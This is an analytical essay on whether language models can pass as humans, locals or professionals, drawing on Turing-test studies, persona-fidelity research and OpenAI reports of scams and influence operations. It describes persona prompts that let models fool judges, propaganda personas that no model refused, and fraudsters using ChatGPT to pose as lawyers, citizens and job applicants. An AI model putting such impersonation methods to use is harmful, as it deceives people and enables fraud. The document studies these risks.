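Sixteen judges mentioned colloquial Finnish as a reason for their choice, in 23 judgements. They took it as a sign of a human every time. They were right twice, wrong 15 times and undecided six times.

In one exchange, a judge asked what advice the respondents would give their ten-year-old selves. One respondent said not to worry so much about what other people think, and to keep up hobbies even if they are a bit embarrassing. The other recommended taking up exercise sooner and buying Bitcoin at 18. The second answer was more specific and funnier, but the judge went by style and chose the first as the human, citing a missing comma and the word *mee*, a spoken form of the verb "go".

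Judging by language makes sense when the pretender is human. It was the most reliable clue in earlier Imitation Games, because outsiders tend to slip when they try to write the way locals talk. The judges in Finland seem to have assumed that a chatbot would also slip, or would write stiffly. But this chatbot had instructions to be casual, while the human respondents had none and may have written a little more carefully than usual because they were in a study.

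The judges were wrong 15 times out of 17 because they noticed a real difference between the answers and drew the wrong conclusion from it, not because they were unable to tell the answers apart. If they had treated slang as a sign of the machine, they would have been right in those 15 cases. A model that passes because people hold an outdated belief about chatbots may stop passing once they drop that belief, at least until someone changes the prompt.

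But the mistake doesn't explain the whole result. Without those 23 judgements, 64 were right, 55 wrong and 36 undecided, for a ratio of only 0.06. Judges did somewhat better when they relied on signs of a personal self, such as memories and tastes (0.14), or on known weaknesses of chatbots (0.29, from just 24 judgements). Evidence of bodily or sensory experience gave a ratio of exactly zero. These categories are rough, since the two researchers initially disagreed about how to classify 39% of the judgements.

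### How much 36 judges can show

A ratio close to zero from a small study is weak evidence that the true ratio is close to zero. The judges' individual scores had a standard deviation of 0.97, so the standard error of the average is 0.97/√36, or about 0.16. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, from roughly −0.30 to 0.36. If every judge makes a firm choice, the Finnish result is therefore compatible with moderately good detection, in which 68% of judges are right, and also with a model that fools nearly two-thirds of them.

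A model passes unless the judges do significantly better than chance, so a small study is easier to pass than a large one. Suppose all 36 judges had been confident, and 23 had identified the model correctly. The ratio would have been 0.28, but with so few judges that is not significantly different from zero, so the model would still have passed. An evaluator who wants to claim that judges cannot identify the model should state beforehand how much detection would count as a failure, then recruit enough judges to rule it out. Narrowing the confidence interval to 0.1 on either side would take about 360 judges.

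The instruction about length may also have helped the model. It told ChatGPT to make each answer about as long as the human's, which removed a common giveaway, because chatbots tend to write too much. Showing both answers at once also hid how quickly each one arrived. There is a case for matching length in a test of culture, since short answers aren't especially Finnish, but someone using a model to pose as a Finn would not normally have a real Finn's reply to match. Segersven and Henttonen say the instruction's effect is unclear and suggest running the game with and without it.

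For a question about culture, the lack of a human outsider is a more serious gap. The judges were looking for a human rather than a Finn, and the genuine respondent was both, so a right answer doesn't show which of the two the judge had recognised. Adding an Estonian who speaks good Finnish as a third player would have helped. If the Estonian had passed as easily as ChatGPT, the judges were probably not testing for Finnishness at all. The model's command of Finnish culture would look much more impressive if the judges had caught the Estonian and missed the model. The earlier difficulties of Finnish Somalis hint at the second outcome, but those games had different judges, who were looking for something else.

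### A test that included human outsiders

Gao, Cranshaw and Thebault-Spieker (2025), in *A Turing Test for "Localness"*, did include human outsiders, but they studied a much smaller community. They recruited 230 people in one county in the American Midwest, about half of whom considered themselves local. Each judge chatted with one partner, who was a local, a nonlocal or one of three models (Llama 2, GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus). The researchers told every partner to come across as a local. The table shows how often the judges believed them.

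| Chat partner | Local judges said "local" | Nonlocal judges said "local" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local person | 22 of 27 | 15 of 17 | 37 of 44 (84%) |
| Nonlocal person posing as local | 10 of 18 | 20 of 23 | 30 of 41 (73%) |
| Model posing as local | 14 of 30 | 11 of 30 | 25 of 60 (42%) |

The models usually failed, though not by much, and the human pretenders did far better. These pretenders had an advantage because they were nonlocals who had lived in the area for more than four years on average. Their situation was closer to that of Collins among the physicists than to that of a scammer on another continent.

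Local judges had some ability to tell real locals from human pretenders, believing 81% of the locals and 56% of the pretenders. Nonlocal judges believed 88% and 87%, so they could not tell the two groups apart. The social scientists who marked Collins's test had the same trouble as the nonlocal judges.

Among local judges, the models did about as well as the human pretenders, and Gao and colleagues found no significant difference between them. Most of the gap in the totals comes from the nonlocal judges, who accepted 20 of 23 human pretenders but only 11 of 30 models. The paper reports no significant difference there either, but it gives a p-value of 6.168, which is impossible because a probability cannot exceed 1. The two acceptance rates are too far apart to attribute to chance.

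A likely reason is that the judges recognised the models as machines and concluded that a machine couldn't be local. They also had to say whether they had been talking to a person, and they identified the models correctly in 46 of 60 chats, though they mistook 37 of the 85 human partners for machines. They suspected the models because of vague descriptions of places, shallow feelings and a lack of personal memories. A newcomer might also describe a place vaguely, but the other two sound more like complaints about a chatbot. The models' low score therefore combines a failure to seem local with a failure to seem human, and we can't tell from the study how much each contributed.

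### Climbers and programmers

There is less evidence about occupations and other skilled groups. Segersven and Arminen (2025), in *Can a machine talk the talk though not climb the rock?*, had rock climbers try to distinguish ChatGPT-4 from a fellow climber. The model passed in several areas of conversation and used the jargon fluently. The climbers identified it by its answers about bodily experience, particularly its unconvincing answers about fear and the discipline of training.

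A machine without a body may not always fail here. Collins and Evans's results with blind people suggest that people can learn to talk about an experience without having it, and climbers talk about fear a great deal. The model may have struggled because they do so mostly in person, at the foot of a cliff, where nobody writes it down, or simply because it was an older model. In the Finnish games, sensory experience didn't help the judges, although there were only 14 such judgements and most were presumably about more ordinary experiences than a climbing fall.

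The only published exchange from the programmers' pilot appears in *Introducing the Competence Imitation Game* (Segersven and Mannila, 2025). A judge asked what the respondents do when they are stuck on a programming task. One respondent gave a tidy sequence of reading the error messages, breaking the problem into parts, looking things up and asking colleagues. The other began by saying that it depends on the problem and ended by mentioning asking whichever colleague would know about the topic. The judge correctly identified the second respondent as the human, partly because the first answer read like a list.

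The model's advice was sound, but its order and completeness revealed that it came from a model. Most users want these qualities from an assistant. The failure reflects default behaviour more than a lack of ability, and a different prompt might have fixed it. Segersven and Mannila don't report how often the programmers were right, so the exchange shows one way to detect a model but not whether it usually works.

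### What a persona prompt changes

The best evidence on prompts comes from a test of whether models can pass as a human of any nationality. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, which the journal *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published in 2026, Jones and Bergen had judges chat for five minutes with a person and a machine side by side. The participants were 126 students at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research.

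The basic prompt told models to convince the judge that they were human and gave them background such as recent news. A second version added a persona, an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Judges took GPT-4.5 for the human in 36% of games with the basic prompt and 73% with the persona. Anyone who had tested the model only with the basic prompt would have badly underestimated what it could do.

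In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Benjamin Bergen says that models can appear human but may be less able to work out how. The Finnish study suggests that models have improved at this, since ChatGPT 5.2 wrote its own persona and then passed with it. However, Segersven and Henttonen didn't run any games without the persona, so it is unclear how much it helped.

Jones and Bergen included a check that the Finnish study lacked. Some judges faced ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, and only 23% of them chose it over the human. The judges were therefore paying enough attention to catch a weak imitator. (The fact that nearly a quarter preferred ELIZA is less reassuring. Some thought it was too rude to be an AI.)

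The students are the closest to insider judges, because they were comparing the machine with another student at their own university. They could ask about the latest slang or where to get lunch on campus. Llama 3.1 with the persona convinced 65% of the Prolific judges but only 45% of the students, which suggests that shared knowledge helps judges identify the machine. Even so, the students mistook GPT-4.5 for their fellow student in 69% of games. The researchers had given the models some of this shared knowledge, including the psychology department's current courses.

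If judges could not tell the human from the machine, each would win half the time. A score of 73% means that the judges were reacting to a real difference but, as with colloquial Finnish, drawing the wrong conclusion from it. Jones and Bergen point out that judges compare each speaker with their own idea of how humans and machines behave, and a slangy, introverted teenager may match their idea of a human better than the average research participant does.

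### The model that almost everyone caught

*A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2026) reports nearly the opposite result. The researchers put participants in supervised rooms at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand and set no time limit. GPT-4-Turbo, playing a student at the university, fooled one judge out of 37. Human impostors did better. When the researchers ran Turing's original game, with a man posing as a woman, the judges were right in only 16 of 37 games.

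That second game shows why the choice of human pretender matters. Men and women in most societies talk to each other all their lives, so a man has had plenty of opportunity to learn how women talk. Even so, Collins and Evans report that judges of both sexes identified the pretender more often than chance in a more refined version of the game. A foreigner posing as a local would probably be easier to catch.

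Temtsin and colleagues suggest that models passed in earlier studies because the time limits were short, but in their own data the length of a game did not predict whether the judge was right. Jones and Bergen repeated their test with 15-minute conversations, slightly longer than the average game against the machine in New Zealand. Judges still took GPT-5 for the human 59% of the time. With Prolific judges, Llama 3.1's success rate was 65% at five minutes and 56% at 15, a difference that could be due to chance.

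The model and the prompt are better explanations. GPT-4-Turbo was already old when the paper appeared in August 2026, and even the later GPT-4o won only 21% of games with the basic prompt in Jones and Bergen's test. The New Zealand prompt also called for formal language with human-style mistakes, a strange mixture for a student making small talk. A test of one old model with one awkward prompt is weak support for Temtsin and colleagues' view that their result may apply to other language models.

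Converting the results to identification ratios makes them easier to compare.

| Pretender | Right | Wrong | Undecided | Identification ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo as a New Zealand student | 36 | 1 | – | 0.95 |
| ELIZA | 102 | 31 | – | 0.53 |
| GPT-4.5, basic prompt | 91 | 50 | – | 0.29 |
| ChatGPT 5.2 as a Finn | 17 | 16 | 3 | 0.03 |
| Men as women, New Zealand | 16 | 21 | – | −0.14 |
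| GPT-5 with persona, 15 minutes | 61 | 89 | – | −0.19 |
| Collins as a physicist | 0 | 2 | 7 | −0.22 |
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69 | 185 | – | −0.46 |

The dashes mark tests in which judges had to choose. Having to choose pushes ratios away from zero, because guesses count as much as firm opinions, so small differences between rows mean little. But the two GPT-4.5 rows differ greatly, and they come from a test that changed only the prompt.

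### Why the studies disagree

The models that did badly as locals, climbers and New Zealand students were all older than the one that passed in Finland, so progress between 2024 and 2026 could explain much of the difference. Prompts could explain some of it too, but careless prompting is unlikely to explain the localness result, because Gao and colleagues refined their prompts over several rounds of pilot tests with 47 people.

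The groups also differ in how hard they are to impersonate. There are millions of Finns, and almost any ordinary answer about hobbies or childhood could have come from one of them. With a narrower subject, a judge can ask questions that have wrong answers, for example about a county's streets and bars or about what frightens climbers. Passing as "a Finn" may therefore be easier than passing as someone from a named suburb of Tampere, even though it sounds harder.

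Finally, the judges had different tasks. In Finland they compared two answers and looked for the human, while in the American county they talked to one partner and decided whether that partner was local. No study has changed the model, the prompt, the group and the task one at a time, so we can't tell how much each affected the results. A useful next study would have the climbers and the county residents judge a current model that wrote its own prompt, and would add a human outsider to each game. The Finnish researchers have made their software public, so this would not be especially difficult.

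So far, there is strong evidence that recent models can pass as ordinary people in a short written conversation, suggestive evidence that they can pass as Finns, and hardly any that they can pass as members of a profession. None of these studies reports how often practising lawyers, doctors or nurses mistake a current model for a colleague. Collins needed about ten years of conversation with physicists to pass as a colleague, under rules that excluded mathematics.

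## Does a higher cultural score mean a better impersonator?

Nobody has measured whether the models that score highest on cultural benchmarks also fool insiders most often. There are good reasons to expect some connection, but stronger reasons to doubt that a benchmark score could replace a test with human judges.

### What the two tasks share

Suppose one model answers a survey as a Brazilian, and another chats with a Brazilian stranger while claiming to come from Recife. Both models need to know local norms and how formal to be, and both need to keep their character consistent across answers. A model that has never come across *jeitinho* will probably do badly at either task. Both tasks also depend on a persona prompt, so anything that makes models follow these prompts more closely should help with both.

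Persona fidelity is a measure of success for both purposes. Developers use it to check simulated customers, and Olejnik (2025), in *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, uses it to test whether small models can keep up political personas in online arguments. Olejnik gave four models eight personas, one of them far right, aggressive and sarcastic. Each model replied in character to 180 threads from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. It replied once to the original post and once to the comment that the poster had found most persuasive, for a total of 11,520 replies across all the models. One of the four, a Qwen model, also judged all the replies, including its own. Its verdicts on style, tone and political stance, each from 1 to 5, gave the score:

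persona fidelity = (style + tone + stance) / 3.

The median score was between 4.1 and 4.3, and no model ever refused. The models' average scores differed by about a third of a point, and the choice of persona mattered more. When the judging model could also see the conversation, one persona's score fell by 0.59 and another's rose by 0.47. Arguing also made the personas more extreme. Depending on the model, 42% to 64% of far-left and far-right personas' replies to the original post counted as extreme, compared with 69% to 85% of their replies to a counter-argument.

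These results are the best argument for a link, because a covert propagandist would want the same quality that makes a simulated respondent useful. But no human read the replies, so we don't know whether a real conservative would have mistaken any of the conservative personas for a fellow conservative. The small differences between models also make it hard to rank them by risk. If the persona matters more than the model, the model with the best score may be little more useful to an impostor than the others.

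Olejnik's separate score for ideology also rewards forcefulness. It gives a weight of 0.6 to how well a reply matches the persona's politics, 0.3 to how forcefully it does so, and 0.1 to the presence of telltale themes. A perfect impersonation of a firebrand can score 4.6, while an equally accurate impersonation of a mild-spoken moderate gets 3.4. Olejnik concludes that extreme personas are more consistent than moderate ones, but the formula would score them higher even if they weren't.

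High persona fidelity may also make an impostor easier to detect. The personas varied little from topic to topic, and Olejnik suggests that an account whose stance and rhetoric never change deserves scrutiny. This is untested, because the study didn't measure how consistent real posters are. If it is right, an account with a very high score could be convincing in any single post but easier to catch over several weeks.

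### Staying in character without sounding natural

Konnelly, Khasanova and colleagues (*Back in Style*, 2026) measure persona fidelity without a judging model. They had ten models play customers, such as an anxious inquirer or a busy multitasker, in conversations with customer-service software. Their new persona prompts set levels for stylistic features such as hedging, politeness and filler words, whereas ordinary prompts describe a personality. One measure checks whether the personas told to hedge most do hedge most. The other uses short sequences of letters to check whether conversations by the same persona resemble each other more than conversations by different personas do. On this measure, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

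With the new prompts, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.67 on the second measure and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.65. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much more capable model than Haiku, scored 0.41. A model's developer was a better predictor of how much it benefited from the new prompts than its capability was.

When the researchers read the conversations, they found that some models met their targets mechanically, which neither measure could detect. Polite customers kept repeating "Thank you so much!", and hesitant ones put "um" at the start of their sentences. These habits earned the models points but would make a human judge suspicious.

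Models used as judges also have trouble, because fluent writing can hide a failure to stay in character. In *Do LLMs Understand Personality?*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2026) had models score one reply that suited a given personality and two plausible near misses. Even when told to reason step by step, GPT-5.4 gave the right reply the highest score in only 46.6% of cases, when guessing would succeed about a third of the time. It reached 97% on an easier set that used opposite personalities. An older Qwen model reached 68.2% on the hard set when it judged separately how the reply approached the task, how it treated the other person and how it was worded, and the researchers averaged the results.

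The structured method is better at measuring whether a reply fits a description. An insider judge instead compares the reply with people they know. A reply can perfectly fit the description of an agreeable Finnish nurse without resembling any nurse a Finn has met.

### Predicting a population

Some tests of simulation don't require the model to speak as anyone. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, combined 20 sets of survey and experimental data, with participants from more than 130 countries. The chat models don't answer the questions in character. They estimate what percentage of a group would choose each option, and the score is

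S = 100 × (1 − distance of the model's estimate from people's answers / distance of an even split from people's answers).

If an even split were 0.4 away from people's answers and the model's estimate were 0.3 away (both figures are invented), the model would score 25 because its distance is 25% smaller. The best of the 45 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8. A good pollster might do well on this test and still be very bad at passing as a Nigerian.

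*When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) shows how much the form of the question matters. On World Values Survey questions, the gap between the models' answers and people's, where 0 means identical, was about 0.04 when the models estimated percentages and between 0.23 and 0.38 when they gave single answers. The models were also no better than simple statistical methods at predicting what particular respondents had said. Most impostors don't have to match a particular person, so that last failure wouldn't hinder them, but models are evidently much better at describing a group than at simulating its members one at a time.

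Training can affect the two abilities differently. Hu's team found that training models to be assistants raised their scores by up to 40 points on questions where people mostly agreed, but lowered them where opinion was most divided, because the training pushes a model towards a single answer. An impostor can safely give a common answer, so the same training could lower a model's score on divisive questions without making it easier to catch.

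Most benchmarks also use a fixed list of questions, so no suspicious judge can follow up on an odd answer. By contrast, the climbers who caught ChatGPT could choose to ask about fear, and a victim who has doubts can ask a fake attorney which courthouse they usually appear in.

When a model does the grading, it may also reward stereotypes. A Finnish character who mentions saunas, lakes and rye bread within five sentences has many recognisable Finnish markers, but a Finn would probably find the performance ridiculous. *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026), which had five African communities evaluate AI-generated stories, found that such markers, however many, were not enough to make a story culturally right. No judging model tracked the communities' opinions reliably in all five settings.

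Other evidence on graders is mixed. Ayad, Mitra and Mukherji (2026), in *CuBEs*, asked 60 people in 12 countries whether short exchanges showed problems such as stereotyping by an AI system. On four of the 11 underlying questions, the majorities in different countries gave opposite answers. The best judging model's agreement with the majorities was 0.633, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. By contrast, *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.93 between GPT-4o's ratings of culture-specific answers and those of native annotators. GPT-4o had a human reference answer to compare each response with, which makes grading much easier, but nobody can write a reference answer for whether an impersonator sounds like a member of the culture.

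Survey scores can also be too unstable to predict which models will impersonate convincingly. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) examined 117 combinations of model and question, and in 42% of them the noise in a model's answers was larger than the cultural differences between models. Even steadier answers would not prove that a survey measures culture.

GPT-5 moved hardly any closer to Japanese survey answers when Luther and Brown told it to answer as an average Japanese person, yet the later ChatGPT 5.2 passed among the Finns whom Segersven and Henttonen recruited. Perhaps a model can miss a country's survey averages badly and still converse convincingly in its language. But the studies used different model versions, countries and prompts, and ChatGPT wrote its own persona. ChatGPT 5.2 might match Finnish survey answers very well, and GPT-5 might fail with Japanese judges.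 Running both the survey test and the impersonation test on one model in one country would be an inexpensive way to check whether the results differ.

### Imitating one particular person

Imitating a named person in front of their friends is harder than passing as a Finn. It also makes the successful parts of an imitation easier to see.

In *IMPersona*, Shi, Jimenez and colleagues (2025) built imitations of 12 people from their private messages, with the consent of everyone whose messages they used. The judges were 114 people who knew the people being imitated. After each three-minute chat, the judge said whether they had been talking to the real person or an AI. Some chats were about general topics, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, and others about personal matters, such as a favourite holiday.

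The researchers gave GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet a sample of the person's messages in the prompt. They also fine-tuned (trained further) a small Llama 3.1 model on the person's messages. Most versions could look up facts in a summary of the message history ("memory" in the table). Judges met one partner at a time, so the identification ratio in the last column is calculated from the published pass rates, as if judges had met the real person and the model equally often.

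| Chat partner | Judged to be the real person | Identification ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Real person | 70.5% | – |
| Llama, all available messages, with memory | 44.4% | 0.26 |
| Llama, all available messages, no memory | 42.1% | 0.28 |
| Llama, 4,000 examples, with memory | 35.1% | 0.35 |
| Llama, 500 examples, with memory | 25.4% | 0.45 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompt and memory | 25.0% | 0.46 |
| o1, prompt and memory | 12.5% | 0.58 |
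| GPT-4o, prompt and memory | 5.4% | 0.65 |

Even the best imitation fooled fewer than half of the judges, who were mostly computer science students with some experience of AI. The judges also mistook the real person for a machine almost 30% of the time. Those who texted the person more often were more accurate, but closeness to the person did not predict accuracy, so a sibling who rarely texts the person may be a poor judge of their texts.

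Shi and colleagues emphasise that a small model with 500 examples exceeded the best prompted model, Claude. But the difference was less than half a percentage point, and each figure had a standard error of about four points, so the two were level. It is still remarkable that the small model matched Claude and did much better than GPT-4o and o1. Those three models were far more capable in general, but they came across as too enthusiastic and polished. The small model would have ranked last of the four on any benchmark of what they know.

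Memory raised the fine-tuned model's average rating in personal conversations from 3.50 to 4.17 on a seven-point scale, but its rating on general topics fell from 3.48 to 3.19, a change small enough to be chance. Sometimes the model forced a remembered fact into a conversation where it didn't belong. Judges were most successful at identifying the AI when they asked about current events or where the person was at that moment, while asking outright whether they were talking to an AI didn't work.

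*Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs* (Schwager, Münker and colleagues, 2026) separates the form of an imitation from its content. It uses conditioned comment prediction, in which a model sees some of a person's past comments and predicts their reply to a new post or article. The study compared these predictions with the real replies of 650 people in each of three languages. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 before and after fine-tuning on comments by other people. Higher is better for shared phrasing, and lower is better for distance in meaning, which runs from 0 to 2.

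| Language | Shared phrasing, before | After | Distance in meaning, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.053 | 0.083 | 0.420 | 0.397 |
| German | 0.065 | 0.095 | 0.509 | 0.504 |
| Luxembourgish | 0.007 | 0.009 | 0.579 | 0.605 |

In all three languages the phrasing came closer to the real replies. The meaning came somewhat closer in English, hardly changed in German and moved further away in Luxembourgish. Another model, Ministral, had been writing Luxembourgish comments that were three times too long. Fine-tuning brought them to almost exactly the right length, but their meaning also moved further from the real replies. These were small models, and a larger one might not have this trouble with Luxembourgish.

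In one of the English examples, the imitation has the right form but the wrong attitude. Someone had complained about a meeting that could have been an email, and the real user laughed and sympathised. The fine-tuned model replied, "You should be grateful you have a job." This is entirely believable as a social media comment, and a stranger would have no reason to suspect it, though a friend of the user might.

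Most of the improvement in English came from learning how people comment in general. Fine-tuning with no information about the user reduced the distance in meaning from 0.615 to 0.418. Adding the user's past comments and a written biography reduced it only a little further, to 0.397. Before fine-tuning, past comments were much more useful than a biography, which on its own led the model to write replies almost five times too long. Most cultural benchmarks use a short description such as "a person born and raised in Japan", which is closer to the biography than to past comments.

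Models also fail to preserve people's opinions when they handle text that a person has already written. *Stance Drift* (2026) measured how often nine models preserved the position taken in debate speeches, and none did so more than 70% of the time. GPT-5.4 usually preserved strong agreement, but it preserved mild agreement in only 14.7% of cases and mild disagreement in 13.6%, both below the 20% expected from choosing among the five positions at random.

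None of these studies measured values directly, and distance in meaning is a crude substitute. Together, the studies suggest that a model can learn how someone writes without learning what they think. Survey benchmarks measure only what people think. Judges who don't know the person can do little with opinions, since somebody holds almost any opinion, and the judges in Finland relied heavily on style. So a survey score and a pass rate may depend on largely different abilities.

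### When better models are better at everything

Even if cultural scores and passing rise together, that might be because stronger models are better at both. Safety benchmarks have the same problem, and Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) introduced the usual check for it in *Safetywashing*. They collected several dozen models' scores on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning, then calculated the first principal component, the weighted combination of scores that best separated the models. For chat models it captured about 71% of the variation, so one number described most of the differences between them. They then measured how closely the ranking on each safety benchmark matched the ranking on that number.

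Some benchmarks followed general capability very closely. MT-Bench, a conversation test meant to measure how well a model meets human preferences, had a correlation of 0.79 with it, while capability tests correlated with each other at only 0.68 on average. Ren and colleagues recommend reporting this correlation for every new safety benchmark, and the advice also suits cultural benchmarks. They warn that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good, because a test that measures nothing would also have a low correlation.

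Cultural benchmarks seem to have the same problem. Across eight models, Hu's team found that simulation scores had a correlation of 0.94 with MMLU-Pro, a hard test of academic knowledge, and 0.48 with a mathematics competition. The 95% confidence interval for the first correlation runs from about 0.69 to 0.99, so the link to academic knowledge is almost certainly strong. With so few models, the second could be anything from slightly negative to 0.89.

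A partial correlation estimates how closely two things are related among models of equal general capability. If c is the cultural score, p is success at passing and g is general capability, it is

r(cp, holding g constant) = (r_cp − r_cg × r_pg) / √((1 − r_cg²)(1 − r_pg²)).

A high correlation between cultural scores and passing can look like strong evidence that the benchmark measures impersonation even when general capability accounts for most of it. Suppose, using invented figures, that this correlation is 0.80, and that general capability has a correlation of 0.90 with cultural scores and 0.85 with passing. The partial correlation, controlling for general capability, is (0.80 − 0.765) / √(0.19 × 0.2775), or about 0.15. Squaring 0.80 and 0.15 shows that cultural scores account for 64% of the variation in passing on their own, but only about 2% of the variation that general capability leaves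 unexplained.

The result is also very sensitive to error. If the first correlation were 0.85, the partial correlation would be 0.37, and if it were 0.75, it would be −0.07. A study with few models couldn't tell these cases apart.

An evaluator who wants to predict which models will pass can use the raw correlation, although a general knowledge test might predict this just as well. The partial correlation is the relevant one for deciding whether cultural training or a cultural leaderboard creates a risk of its own.

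General capability is hard to hold constant because, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, the main factor behind a set of benchmark scores is often little more than model size. The thesis proposes a statistical model that separates size from capability, so that size influences capabilities and capabilities influence scores, with some measurement error. This version predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks more accurately. Success at impersonation may not follow size closely, though, since a small Llama imitated people's texts better than GPT-4o did.

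### The missing study

To settle the question, a study would need to measure many models' cultural benchmark scores and insider-judged identification ratios for the same cultures, then calculate the partial correlation between the two with general capability held constant. No study appears to have done this. The Finnish experiment has the right kind of judges but only one model, and *IMPersona* has several models but no cultural benchmark.

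About 30 models would be a reasonable start, enough to detect a strong partial correlation of 0.5 about four times in five. They wouldn't be enough to settle the invented case above. The confidence interval around 0.15 would run from roughly −0.23 to 0.49, and reliably detecting a link that weak would take about 350 models. The researchers should choose models from several developers and include some with equal general capability but very different cultural scores, since these are the most informative.

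Both tests should use the local language and the same persona prompts. Giving GPT-4.5 a persona doubled its success in Jones and Bergen's Turing test, and an effect that large could hide the differences between models. Several prompts for each culture would be sensible, including one that the model writes itself.

The judges should compare each model with a member of the culture. The study should also include two things the Finnish one lacked: a human outsider, and separate questions about whether the writer is human and whether the writer belongs to the culture. *PersonaFactory* (2026), a project on imitating writing styles, has a similar protocol. Raters judge how well a message matches a style "without caricature", and in a separate task they decide whether a person or a model wrote it. They rate linguistic plausibility only in varieties of a language that they know well.

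The main obstacle is probably the time judges would need. If judges vary as much as the Finnish ones did, 100 judgements per model in each culture would give each identification ratio a standard error of about 0.10. Testing 30 models in three cultures would then take 9,000 judgements, and at ten minutes each, the judging alone would take 1,500 hours.

A smaller experiment could test the causal claim more directly. Researchers could train a single model until its cultural score rises substantially, and have the same kind of insiders judge it before and after. General capability would stay nearly constant, which they could confirm with ordinary benchmarks. They should also train a second copy on an equal amount of casual conversation from the same country, because any training on local text might improve a model's style. If the first copy's benchmark score rose but it was the second that became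 more convincing to the judges, the benchmark would be measuring something that an impostor does not need.

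## What do fraudsters and influence operators use cultural imitation for?

Much of the public evidence about how impostors work comes from OpenAI, which bans accounts for misuse and publishes case studies about them. These users relied on ChatGPT mainly to translate, polish and mass-produce text. Some of that text had to sound American, Argentine or lawyerly, but sounding convincing was only part of the deception. In the operation that OpenAI considers the most successful, real Latin Americans did much of the work without knowing who employed them.

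### Lawyers, receptionists and job applicants

Operation "False Witness", the fake-law-firm scam, targeted people who had already lost money to another fraud. OpenAI believes the scammers were very likely in Cambodia. They invented at least six law firms and also posed as real attorneys and as the FBI's internet crime unit. They promised to recover victims' money and charge nothing until they had, but then asked for a deposit, a consultation fee or a 15% "service fee" in advance.

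ChatGPT translated the scammers' chats with victims, wrote promotional posts, and produced props such as a fake New York State Bar Association membership card. The scammers' own messages suggest that some victims lost thousands of dollars each, though OpenAI could not verify this. The FBI warned the public about the scam and said that it preyed particularly on the elderly.

A real attorney would quickly have seen through parts of the performance. The scammers told victims that they worked under the supervision of the International Criminal Court, which tries people for crimes such as genocide and does not recover stolen savings. The name may still have reassured a frightened pensioner. The scammers never had to fool an insider such as a lawyer, so a model that could do so might not have earned them much more.

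Operation "Date Bait", also very likely run from Cambodia, targeted young men in Indonesia. The scammers bought social media adverts for a fake dating and escort service and aimed them at men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. A chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist greeted the men who clicked and sent them to a messaging app, where the scammers continued the romance with both human and automated replies. A "mentor" then talked the men into paying for a series of increasingly expensive "tasks".

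The role in this case was a job rather than a nationality. The scam centre already employed Indonesian-speaking workers who had the cultural knowledge, and ChatGPT translated between them and their Chinese-speaking supervisors. The model probably saved the gang a lot of labour, but the workers could sound right to Indonesians without it.

The scammers' messages suggest they were handling hundreds of targets at a time and taking in thousands of dollars a day, though OpenAI again could not confirm this. The published amounts also need checking, because OpenAI converts a demand one victim received for 20.5 million rupiah to $12,000, when it was worth about $1,200 at the exchange rate of the time.

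OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) describes people who applied for remote programming jobs under false identities. Their methods matched those of known North Korean schemes, though OpenAI could not establish where they were from. In earlier campaigns they had used ChatGPT to invent applicants, often supposedly living in the United States, with false careers at well-known companies. By June they were automating the résumés and using the model to answer interview questions as they came up. They also looked for people in the United States to receive company laptops. OpenAI could not tell how many of them got jobs.

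In this kind of fraud, a programmer often interviews the supposed programmer, so the person judging the imitation may well be an insider. Skill at imitating a professional should therefore matter more here than it did for the fake lawyers. But the applicants also had ChatGPT complete their coding assignments, and solving those correctly takes ordinary programming ability. A coding benchmark would measure that ability better than any role-play test.

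### Ordinary citizens

The simplest influence operations post comments in the names of ordinary people. OpenAI's *STORM-2035* (2025) describes one with likely links to Iran. The operators wrote prompts in Persian, had ChatGPT produce short comments in English and Spanish about American, British, Irish and Venezuelan politics, and posted them on X while posing as residents of those countries. Without a model, they would have needed someone fluent in both languages. But the imitation didn't have to be deep, because a comment of a line or two gives readers very little to judge.

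OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) reports that two groups in China also used cultural imitation to target Americans. One probably belonged to a private technology company working for provincial governments. It posted comments written as if by Americans from various backgrounds, complaining that data centres were raising household electricity bills, alongside links to genuine news stories. The other group criticised American tariffs and technology policy, and often asked the model to write comments in a colloquial tone.

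The first group also invented Chinese immigrants in the United States, including students, mothers, clerks and investors. These characters sent encouraging messages to a former Chinese police officer who now lives in America and makes YouTube videos, hoping for more criticism of the country. An operator in China has much less to learn to play a Chinese immigrant than to play a Midwestern retiree, and slightly foreign English would fit the role.

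Most of the posts that OpenAI found from the two groups drew little or no response. A network that defended an alleged Russian cult leader arrested in Argentina also got little response. Its members, very likely based in Pakistan, Armenia and Uruguay among other places, ran Facebook pages that posed as Argentine news outlets and filled them with text that ChatGPT wrote in Argentine Spanish. They also commented on *Rolling Stone*'s posts about music to complain about the magazine's coverage of the case. One of these comments, which may have been in perfect Spanish but had nothing to do with the post, got the reply "eh????".

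### Scholars and journalists

A message can spread further under an expert's name than under an ordinary citizen's. The Russian operators who told ChatGPT to hide their linguistic traces were promoting the International Burke Institute, a self-described expert community that gives an address in Israel. Its website ranks countries by "sovereignty" in a way that favours Russia and lists famous scholars among its experts.

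The operators used ChatGPT only to write social media posts for the institute and replies to other people's posts. They stole most of the scholarship on its site, so they didn't need a model that could write like a political scientist. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reports that 34 of 36 sampled articles were copies of work published elsewhere, sometimes under the wrong name. One article on migration carried the name and photograph of an Australian professor of food science.

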